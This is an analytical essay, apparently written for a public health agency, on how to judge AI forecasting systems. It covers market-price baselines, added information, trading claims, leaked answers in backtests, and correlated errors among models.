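The analysis is pseudonymous, though its code is public, so others can check it. Its most important weakness is that the summary describes the 442 as worse than the price in their prompts, but the test uses the price on the due date, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the one in the prompt. A system that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the test's benchmark, and might well be counted among the 442. A comparison with the older price is fairer.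 Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying that price, which is still three quarters of them, but this count is not adjusted for luck.

Many of the 527 entries are also ForecastBench's own runs of standard models, including old ones, with different prompts, rather than rival products. Because such entries dominate the count, it is weak evidence about the best specialist systems.

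The evidence on Cassi AI is less clear than the author suggests. The author argues that its result needs no correction for multiple tests because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out the system beforehand. But the institute did so because the system ranked high on largely the same questions, so luck may have helped it get chosen. This objection doesn't apply to the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. The correction is very strict, though. A lone winner among 527 would need a p-value below about 0.0001, and 2,000 redraws can't produce one below 0.0005, so no lone winner could have passed. Cassi AI's p-value was 0.004, which would have failed even with more redraws, but the finding that "none beat the price" partly reflects how strict the test was.

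The reanalysis is good evidence that most entries on the benchmark are no more accurate than the forecast they were given, but it doesn't settle whether the best one or two are more accurate.

### What a forecast adds to the price

An AI forecast that doesn't beat the price can still be worth having if it adds information. One way to check is to mix the two:

mix = (1 − w) × price + w × AI forecast

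The information that an AI forecast adds to a market price is the Brier score of the price minus the Brier score of a mix of the two. Suppose a market had covered four questions about the bird flu strain, and the health agency had given the price and an AI forecast equal weight (w = 0.5).

| Question | Outcome | Price | AI forecast | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trial starts on time | Yes | 70% | 40% | 55% |
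| Country bans poultry imports | No | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Human case in a new country | No | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Parliament votes emergency funds | Yes | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Brier score | | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.182 |

The AI forecaster is less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market price lowers the Brier score by 0.013. A second system that copied the price would score 0.195 and rank above the first, but combining it with the price would leave the score at 0.195. An agency that already follows the market should therefore prefer the first system, despite its worse score.

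Analysts choose the weight w from data, and they have to test it on questions they did not use to choose it. Otherwise the mix can never look worse than the price, because setting w = 0 gives the price itself.

Alur and colleagues ran this test on 322 heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates in each, for a total of 1,610 questions. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111, their AI system 0.126, and a mix of the two 0.106. The best mix gave the AI forecast a third of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. The gain of 0.005 over the market price is about what a forecaster would get by correcting an error of seven percentage points on every question. That gain is modest but useful. However, the five forecasts on each market are far from independent, and the firm that built the system ran the test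 itself, as a backtest.

On 76 easier ForecastBench market questions, the same system scored 0.075 against 0.097 for the market price. Mixing the price into its forecast made the score slightly worse, but this doesn't show that the market had nothing to add. The price was in the system's prompt, so the forecast already included the market's information. Without the price in its prompt, the system scored 0.085.

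Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, with market prices hidden from their system and market websites blocked. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a more negative result with far more data. The company, which builds forecasting systems, analysed about 371,000 forecasts by standard models in 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. It measured how much the log score improved when the AI forecast was added to a statistical model that already included the market price. The average gain was 0.001, compared with 0.09 for superforecasters, and newer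 models did no better than old ones. If the price implies a 60% probability for the outcome that occurs, a gain of 0.09 raises that probability to about 66%, while a gain of 0.001 leaves it almost unchanged.

The figure for superforecasters is much less certain than the one for models because it comes from 56 questions in a single round. Part of their advantage may also come from newer information. On those questions, Vaticinus Research gives the market price a Brier score of 0.131, while *The Copier Line* gives the due-date price 0.100 on almost the same set. If the first score is for the older price in the prompt, as seems likely, the market erased much of the superforecasters' advantage within ten days.

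The two studies of added information conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of systems. Alur and colleagues tested a system that searches repeatedly and pools many runs, whereas Vaticinus Research mostly tested models given a short prompt and at most a few news summaries. In the Vaticinus data, outside entries with research tools averaged a gain of 0.004, but nearly all of it came from one round. Research probably enables an AI forecaster to add information to a market price, but the evidence is thin.

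*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) fits that explanation. It tested six models, without search, on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that closed after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer versions were no more accurate than the older ones. Forecasting the overall frequency of Yes for every question would have scored 0.216. The study didn't compare the models with market prices, so it can't show whether the models' forecasts contained information that the prices lacked. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) made that comparison and found that models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's on the same date.

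### Where the price is weakest

Averages over all markets may hide the cases in which an AI forecast is worth having. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on 150 markets at Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, at five points in each market's life. The models could search but were not shown the price. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after a market opened, but 83% higher shortly before it closed. Few people have traded when a market opens, so its price contains less information than it will later.

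Claude's accuracy relative to the market also depended on how close the price was to 50%. When the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude's Brier score was 30% lower (better) than the market's, but when it was below 10% or above 90%, Claude's was 69% higher. The pattern was stronger when the two forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points. Claude did better in 81% of those cases when the price was near 50%, but in only 20% when it was near 0% or 100%.

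These figures come without confidence intervals, and the cases overlap because each market appears up to five times. The test was also a backtest, so any later news that got through the search filter would have helped the models most at the early dates. Still, the second result is relevant to risk forecasting, because prices for disasters are usually below 10%. At such prices, a model can differ from traders by more than 20 points only by giving the event a higher probability. Most of these alarms were false. The sample provides almost no evidence about the opposite case, in which an AI forecaster gives 2% and people give 20%.

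### Volunteer panels

Earlier claims that AI had matched the crowd were about a weaker kind of crowd. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and compared them with those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the "silicon crowd" rivalled the human one, which was surprising at the time because single models had done poorly. However, a test with 31 questions can detect only a large difference between the two crowds.

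A market is harder to match than a panel of volunteers who forecast once. The panel's median doesn't change when news arrives, while a trader who sees the news first can make money by moving the price. The median also gives people who know nothing about a question the same weight as everyone else. In a market, those people can stay out, and if they trade badly they lose money to better-informed traders. Ten more days of trading cut the Brier score by 9% between the two ForecastBench prices, which shows the value of updating.

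The health agency's virologists are more like the panel than the market, because they give an estimate that may go unrevised for months. An AI forecaster might beat that estimate simply because someone reruns it every morning, but the agency could also ask its virologists to update their estimate daily.

### Trading profits

If an AI forecaster is more accurate than the market, its owner should be able to make money by trading on its forecasts. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that a startup founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believed them, but he published no trading records.

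The second claim could easily be luck, as the blogger acknowledged. The first is harder to attribute to luck, because at fair prices a trader with no special knowledge has at most one chance in 57,000 of multiplying a stake 57,000-fold, whatever the betting strategy. If the blogger's report is complete, the AI almost certainly had some advantage. But the report may omit money added along the way or other trading accounts that failed. Either would change the calculation, and only records could show whether either happened.

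Even a real profit may have little to do with good judgment about the future. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this on hundreds of markets a week. Suppose news breaks that makes an event 90% likely while its contract still sells for 40 cents. The first trader to notice makes money, even though everyone else would have reached the same forecast within the hour. That speed is very useful on Kalshi but hardly helps an agency that has a month to decide. The founder doubted that he could repeat his success, since his AI had already made the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

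Some profit of this kind is normal even in a good market. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz that if prices already contained all information, nobody would pay to gather any. Prices therefore have to stay slightly wrong to reward the people who gather it.

A forecaster can also profit while being less accurate than the market. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example in which an event has a true chance of 60%, the market price implies 50% and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is much further from the truth than the market, but pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average. An accurate forecaster can also fail to profit by betting badly. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, prove that the right betting rule turns better accuracy into expected profit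 if the market is liquid enough.

Founders whose systems lost money have little reason to tell a blogger, and experiments that report every account show worse results. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where the models could pick their own markets, the average loss was about 1%. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes models that are as accurate as the market but still fail to break even, as one would expect, since matching the price gives no advantage and trading has costs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two whole fleets of agents trading cryptocurrency, one with 3,505 user-funded accounts, and finds no sign that either could predict price movements.

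These were general models with simple tools, so their losses don't refute the claims of specialist firms. But they show that judging AI trading only by its winners would be misleading. A Metaculus tournament on financial questions, where the organiser kept the scores, is better evidence for the specialists. A bot from Preseen, the company behind the $2 million claim, finished ahead of every human entrant.

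### Risks without a liquid market

Most high-stakes risks have no prediction market price that a forecaster could usefully copy. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. A contract on whether one strain of bird flu will spread between people within two years would tie up traders' money for a long time, so few people would trade it, and the virologists who know most might not trade at all.

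For such a question, the agency should disregard any score that a system earned with market prices in its prompt. Removing the prices hurts some systems much more than others. Without them, ForecastBench's own models did barely better than answering 50% every time, while the Brier score of the system built by Alur and colleagues rose only from 0.075 to 0.085. Outside entries such as Cassi AI's have no matching runs without prices, so the agency can't infer from their rank on market questions how they would do on the flu strain. A vendor could provide that comparison by repeating its tests with market prices withheld and forecasting sites blocked.

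An AI forecaster may also compare better where no market exists, because the alternative is weaker. The *TimeSeek* results on newly opened markets suggest this, and Vaticinus Research cautions that its own finding applies only where a liquid price exists. But new markets on elections and sports are a poor guide to pandemics, and an AI forecast can beat a weak alternative and still be inaccurate.

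The agency can still measure how much information the AI forecaster adds, using the panel's estimate as the baseline instead of a market price. It would collect past questions on which both the panel and the AI gave probabilities in advance, and check whether combining their forecasts is more accurate than using the panel's alone. It should also check the sources for the AI's 2% estimate. If the AI took that figure from a thinly traded contract it found in a search, relying on it would mean overruling the virologists because of a few traders' bets.

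## Tests on past events and the problem of leaked answers

The gains that Alur and colleagues measured over market prices and the gains on newly opened Kalshi markets both came from backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events whose outcomes the testers already know. Developers use backtests because live tests are slow, while a backtest on last year's questions gives a result the same day.

Testing on past events is even more attractive for rare risks. If a type of outbreak has a 2% chance of occurring, a live test with 100 such questions will include only about two outbreaks. Tests on past events can use pandemics, wars and financial crises whose outcomes are already known. A vendor could tell the health agency that its system, given only the news up to December 2019, estimated a 40% chance of a pandemic within a year. The agency would need to know whether the forecast came from that news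 or from training data that covered the pandemic.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways that information from after the supposed forecast date can reach a model. They have no proof that such leaks inflated any particular published result, but they found leaks in several of the datasets behind those results.

### Outcomes learned in training

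To keep a model from recalling outcomes, testers use only questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff. But the cutoff is only a rough guide that developers publish to warn users when answers may be out of date.

OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model's answers denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, its answer stated that Biden and Xi had met in San Francisco on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

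A developer's own pages sometimes give different dates for the end of a model's training data. One Anthropic page lists August 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 as the end of its training data. A help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives August 2025 as the end of the training data. A backtest on events from autumn 2025 would be free of leaked answers if the help page is right, but might not be if the training data runs to January 2026.

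Some testers instead tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Some of the questions had resolved before any model's cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the accuracy gap between the two groups. The later questions were hardly more difficult, judging by Metaculus users' Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. The models' scores averaged 0.11 and 0.24.

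The model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of the answers mentioned nothing from after the date limit, yet the gap remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, though it cited a historical rate of 10–20%. The lower figure may reflect good judgment or a memory of 2023, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

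### Search results from after the forecast date

A backtest must also keep later web pages away from the AI forecaster, usually with a search engine's date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limiting results to before 2020. The first result had the wrong date. The second explained how the Electoral College works, a subject few people connected with that date before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The results of a search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

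The Wuhan results may all be genuine pages from 2018, but their ranking leaks information because the search engine uses later data to choose among old pages. In a backtest on pandemics, an AI forecaster would get a hint from this ranking even if it read nothing written after 2018, and no filter on the text of the pages could remove that hint.

Edited pages are a more ordinary problem. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common they are. The researchers ran date-filtered Google searches for 393 Metaculus questions, collected about 100 pages for each, and had a language model grade every page for leaks. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the date limit. For 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

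One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database first published in 2017, to which its editors had added launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, one result was a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025. There was no war in the timeline, which was enough to infer that the answer was no.

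These leaks can make a weak forecaster look excellent. El Lahib and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with about 70 leak-free pages per question, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues. The effect in an ordinary backtest is probably smaller, because the study used only questions with at least one revealing page and gave the model those pages without the clean ones. Still, the leak-free pages barely helped this model, so a developer who saw its score improve after adding search could easily mistake the effect of leaks for skill.

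### Questions that give away the answer

A question can leak its answer by being in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester in 2025 collects only questions that have already resolved, this one can be included only if the answer is No.

Questions with distant deadlines can also leak their answers when a dataset includes only resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues found one in a published dataset that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The dataset contained only questions resolved by January 2024, and this one could resolve that early only if a war had occurred, so the answer had to be Yes. Many questions about risk take this form. If a tester gathers questions about whether an outbreak will occur within two years and keeps those that resolved within the first year, the answer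 to all of them is Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and at least 10% of those in another could be answered this way, without forecasting.

Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers report what happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no documents. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

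The human forecasters in such a comparison usually made their forecasts at the time, without these clues. Such a leak may be equally available to every AI system, leaving their ranking unchanged but inflating all their scores relative to the human forecasters' scores.

### Fifteen models on 254 questions

Leakage can also change how AI systems compare with one another. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, published in July 2026, Igor Douven asked 15 models without search access 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold. Five were small models run on a local computer, and ten were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The first 208 questions resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, so many of the outcomes could have been in some models' training data. To avoid leaked answers, Douven made a separate set from the 48 of these that resolved after 1 September 2025, which is later than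 any training cutoff he lists, and 46 new questions.

| Brier score of the group's average forecast | Original 208 questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Small models' excess error | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The small models did about equally badly on both sets, and nearly all of the change came from the commercial models. The gap was 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set, so a different mix of questions explains little of the fall. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven cautions that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking.

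All four scores in the table are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The clean comparison is therefore between two groups with little ability to predict the answers. Their similar scores are unsurprising, and don't show that commercial models lose their advantage when they can search for current news.

Douven also compared ways of combining the 15 forecasts. On the clean questions, the plain average scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. A logistic regression, with a weight for each model fitted to the 160 older questions, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Nine of the regression's 15 weights were negative, meaning that a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

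Douven attributes the gain to the wisdom of crowds, but much of it may come from correcting overconfidence. He found a formula that uses only two models' forecasts and scored 0.243, nearly as good as the regression. It applies the logistic function to Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. A forecaster who stays that close to 50% will score near 0.25 on almost any set of questions.

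Douven compared the models' forecasts with Manifold's prices on the date of each model's cutoff, and the models' Brier scores averaged 1.95 times the market's. For questions that had already closed by the cutoff, the method used the closing price, so the comparison is only partly a test of forecasting. About three quarters of the original questions had already closed for the newest Claude models. For the two models with the oldest cutoffs, most of the questions were still in the future, and the market scored about 0.23 while the models scored about 0.40.

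The market's win is nevertheless more reliable than the ranking of the models, because leaked answers would have helped the models and they still lost. Douven's comparison also favoured GPT-5.4 by mistakenly dating its cutoff to September 2024, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives 31 August 2025. Using the market's August 2025 price, the model's error was about 2.6 times the market's instead of 1.7 times.

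### Dating a model's reasons

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Their method splits these reasons into individual claims and searches for the date when each claim first became public. It then reruns the forecast with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one changes the result. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from claims first made public after the date limit.

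Suppose a model must forecast whether a pandemic will occur, using only information available on 1 December 2019. It cites the frequency of past pandemics, gaps in disease surveillance, and a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China did not report the cluster to the World Health Organization until 31 December, so the claim about the cluster is leaked information. If that claim accounts for 60% of the influence on the forecast, the leakage rate is 60%.

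Three models answered 1,942 old questions without search, instructed only to respect the date limit, and their leakage rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.2%. With date-filtered search, the rates rose to 4.7–13.1%. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the rates without search were below 1%, so the leak-detection method rarely raises false alarms. With search, they were 17% or more. The models could not have memorized these outcomes, so the leaks must have come from the pages they found.

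Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that discards the late claims, searches again, and makes the final forecast from approved claims alone. It cut leakage to between 0.8% and 1.8% on the old questions, but Brier scores worsened by 0.003 to 0.015 compared with unfiltered search.

In a harder test, one model had to rank groups of five large American companies by their stock returns from December 2019 to June 2020. It was supposed to use only information that was public on 1 December 2019. The score was a rank correlation, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. With search, the model scored 0.724, and 73% of the influence on its answers came from leaked claims. With the filter, it scored 0.613, and the leaked share was 12%. On Supreme Court cases, where the precedents are public long before the ruling, the filter barely reduced the model's performance.

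Zhang and colleagues describe the filtered stock score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before COVID-19. That seems optimistic, because they also say that nobody in December 2019 could have anticipated the events that drove those returns. Some of the remaining skill may come from memory that the filter missed. The method examines only stated reasons, so it would flag no claims in the ceasefire forecast. A low leakage rate is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is free of leaked information, though a high rate is good evidence of leakage.

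### Adjusting the score

Leakage that can't be detected in a model's stated reasons may still be detectable in its scores. Testers often compare a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are much better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check raises false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four still did better on the older half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about a year later, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores can't distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions the backtest contains.

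Their solution is to bring in a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers:

leakage = (later score − earlier score, tested model) − (later score − earlier score, clean model)

Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.16 and 0.20 on the same questions. The tested model's score worsened by 0.06 and the clean model's by 0.04. The difference of 0.02 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.14. Where no suitable clean model exists, testers can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. Outdated knowledge would raise the error gradually, so a sudden jump suggests that the model had memorized earlier outcomes. The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it can't be used to correct the whole backtest.

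Zhang and Stadie checked the method by planting leaks. They trained two copies of one model on the same documents about 988 questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy trained with the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 lower when there were 64 documents per question, but the two copies did equally well when there were none. The jump appeared at the right date in the copy with planted leaks.

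Among leading commercial models, the method found one clear case of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). It found no significant leakage in the other models, but those tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.1. The superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench in January 2026 was 0.017, so the tests could easily miss a leak large enough to reverse that result. The method also assumes that the model has no search access, so it doesn't cover the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues measured.

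The choice of clean model also affects the estimate. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055, because a weak model has little recent knowledge that can become outdated. Douven's small models have the same drawback, so part of the fall from 35.8% to 8.9% could come from the commercial models' background knowledge becoming outdated.

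### What ten leaked answers can do

Suppose the health agency's panel answered 100 questions about outbreaks while they were still open, and its Brier score was 0.160. An AI forecaster then answers the same questions in a backtest. Without leaks it would score 0.170, which is worse than the panel, but suppose it already knows ten of the answers.

| What the AI forecaster knows | Brier score |
|---|---|
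| No answers | 0.170 |
| Ten answers of average difficulty | 0.153 |
| Ten surprising answers, half remembered | 0.122 |
| Ten surprising answers | 0.106 |
| Panel, for comparison | 0.160 |

In the second row, the error on ten typical questions disappears and the score falls by a tenth, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The surprising answers are events that happened even though the AI forecaster would have given them a 20% chance without the leak. Each of those forecasts has a squared error of 0.64, so the ten together account for more than a third of the forecaster's total error.

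If a model half remembers that an event happened, its forecast moves halfway from the 20% it would have given without the memory to the true answer of 100%. The forecast is then 60%, and the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, which is three quarters of the gain from remembering fully. Zhang and Stadie give the general rule that the gain is b × w × (2 − w), where b is the squared error without the memory and w is the fraction of the distance that the forecast moves toward the truth. Even a vague memory that something went wrong in 2020 can therefore reduce a model's error a great deal.

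### Why famous disasters are the worst test cases

By this rule, leakage is greatest where an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it heavily, as with a pandemic or a financial crash. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how readily the model Llama 3.3 70B gives a definite answer about a company's past when it has no documents to work from. For stock news, the measure peaked in 2020, at about 0.88 out of 1. For companies' investment plans, it was far lower throughout but also peaked in 2020, with a second peak in 2008. When asked with no context whether Amazon's investment rose in the third quarter of 2020, the model put the probability of a rise at about 97%.

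Telling a model to ignore later knowledge also works less well for prominent events. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this instruction closed 91% of the accuracy gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones. Searches leak more later information when the questions are older. El Lahib and colleagues found such information on about 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for those from 2025.

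A test built from COVID-19, the 2008 crash and the invasion of Ukraine is also biased, because it contains only events that happened. A system that always predicts catastrophe would get a perfect score. The test should include false alarms too, such as the American swine flu scare of 1976, which led to mass vaccination against an epidemic that never came, although a model's training data may also include how those ended.

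In principle, testers could train a model only on text from before the disaster. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models built this way, one for each year. In its test of predicting stock returns from headlines, a version trained on later text earned 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), against 28.3 for versions that were not. But such models are much weaker than leading commercial ones, so testing what a small model trained on text up to 2019 would have predicted about COVID-19 reveals little about the system the agency is considering buying.

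For that system, the only clean questions come from the months after its latest training data. Paleka and colleagues point out that this window is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. A clean backtest of a leading model therefore covers only a few recent months and, like a live tournament, contains few if any catastrophes, so it loses most of the advantage the agency would want from a backtest for rare risks.

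### Checking a claimed win over experts

The health agency can put these questions to a vendor who says that an AI forecaster has beaten experts:

1. Did the vendor record the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes? If so, the answers could not have leaked, and the agency can turn to the fairness and size of the comparison.
2. Did the developer release the model before the events happened? The release date is the only firm limit on what a model learned in training, provided that nobody has updated it since. If the vendor relies on a published cutoff, questions from the next few months shouldn't count. An instruction to ignore later events is no safeguard.
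3. Where did the search results come from? An archive of pages saved before each forecast date is acceptable, but a date filter on Google is not. Even an archive can leak if a present-day search engine chooses which pages to show.
4. Who wrote the questions, and when? The writers must not have known the outcomes, and the test should include only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the test date. It should include scares that came to nothing.
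5. Did the experts answer the same questions on the same dates, and could the system find their forecasts? A system that copied the experts has not shown that it can replace them.
6. How few leaked answers would erase the win? A lead of 0.01 over 100 questions is a total of 1.0 in squared error, and two remembered surprises worth 0.64 each would cover it. If the vendor cites a leakage test that found nothing, the smallest leak that test could detect should be smaller than the lead.
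7. Does the win hold from several starting dates? A system that happened to assume the right winner of the 2024 US election would do very well on questions about American politics in 2025, and might do badly in any other year.

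## Measurements of how far AI forecasters make the same errors

An agency that doubts the 2% from one AI forecaster can ask several others and take the average. Developers have had good results from combining forecasts. The bot team that came so close to the Pros in 2026 used the median forecast of ten systems, and the leading entries on ForecastBench combine several forecasts of their own. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one forecaster to the next. If every system overlooks the same evidence about the flu strain, they can all give a probability that is too low, and averaging won't correct it.

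### Why an average beats its typical member

Suppose three AI forecasters put the chance that the strain will spread between people at 2%, 5% and 11%, and it then does. Their squared errors average 0.8850, while their mean forecast, 6%, has a squared error of 0.8836. Averaging therefore reduces the error by 0.0014, which is exactly the average squared distance of the three forecasts from 6%.

The same relation holds for any forecasts and either outcome. If f is one member's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts and o the outcome, each error splits into two parts:

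f − o = (f − m) + (m − o)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term drops out, because the distances f − m add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s, and that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to language models:

squared error of the average = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from their mean

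The last term is the members' disagreement. It can't be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never higher than the members' mean squared error. It can be higher than the best member's, as in this example, where the forecaster who said 11% had a squared error of 0.792.

The agency can calculate disagreement today for a question that won't resolve for two years, because disagreement doesn't depend on the outcome. Averaging the three AI forecasts improves on their average squared error by only 0.0014. For the AI forecaster's 2% and the virologists' 20%, the disagreement is 0.0081, nearly six times as large. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because adding a forecaster who picks numbers at random increases it but usually increases the average error by more.

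### How many forecasters a group is worth

Correlation measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. Take k equally good forecasters whose errors each have variance v, with a correlation of r between every pair. The variance of their average error is then

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Independent forecasters would have an r of zero, and n of them would reach a variance of v/n. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

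effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters | Any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The idea of an effective number of independent models comes from survey statistics, where a hundred interviews on one street provide less information than a hundred across a country. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965 and calculates that five models classifying software were worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled items whose correct labels were known. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, and their effective number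 was 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, whereas independent errors would be expected to make all nine wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

### Three models on 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for forecasting. Spiro gave three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question and its background text, had no search tools, and had to reply with a single number. Spiro then subtracted the outcome from each forecast and correlated the models' errors.

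The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. All three models also overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084.

Many of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and found a mean correlation of 0.78. This check is crude, since it would miss an outcome that only one or two models had memorized.

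At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters, and adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1.30. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3 for three models, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models. With either figure, the second and third models add almost nothing.

### Shared luck

The 0.77 partly reflects luck, though, because the errors are measured against yes-or-no outcomes. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 20% chance, they will both be 80 points too low if it happens and 20 points too high if it doesn't. Over many such events their errors will correlate perfectly, even though neither misjudged the probability.

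Suppose instead that one forecaster always says 25% and the other always says 15%. Their errors are −75 and −85 points when an event happens, and +25 and +15 when it doesn't. The correlation is still 1, so the formula treats the pair as a single forecaster and implies that averaging is useless. But one forecaster is 5 points too high and the other is 5 points too low, so their average of 20% is exactly right. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.1625, of which 0.16 is due to unavoidable chance. The average scores 0.16, so averaging removes all of the avoidable error.

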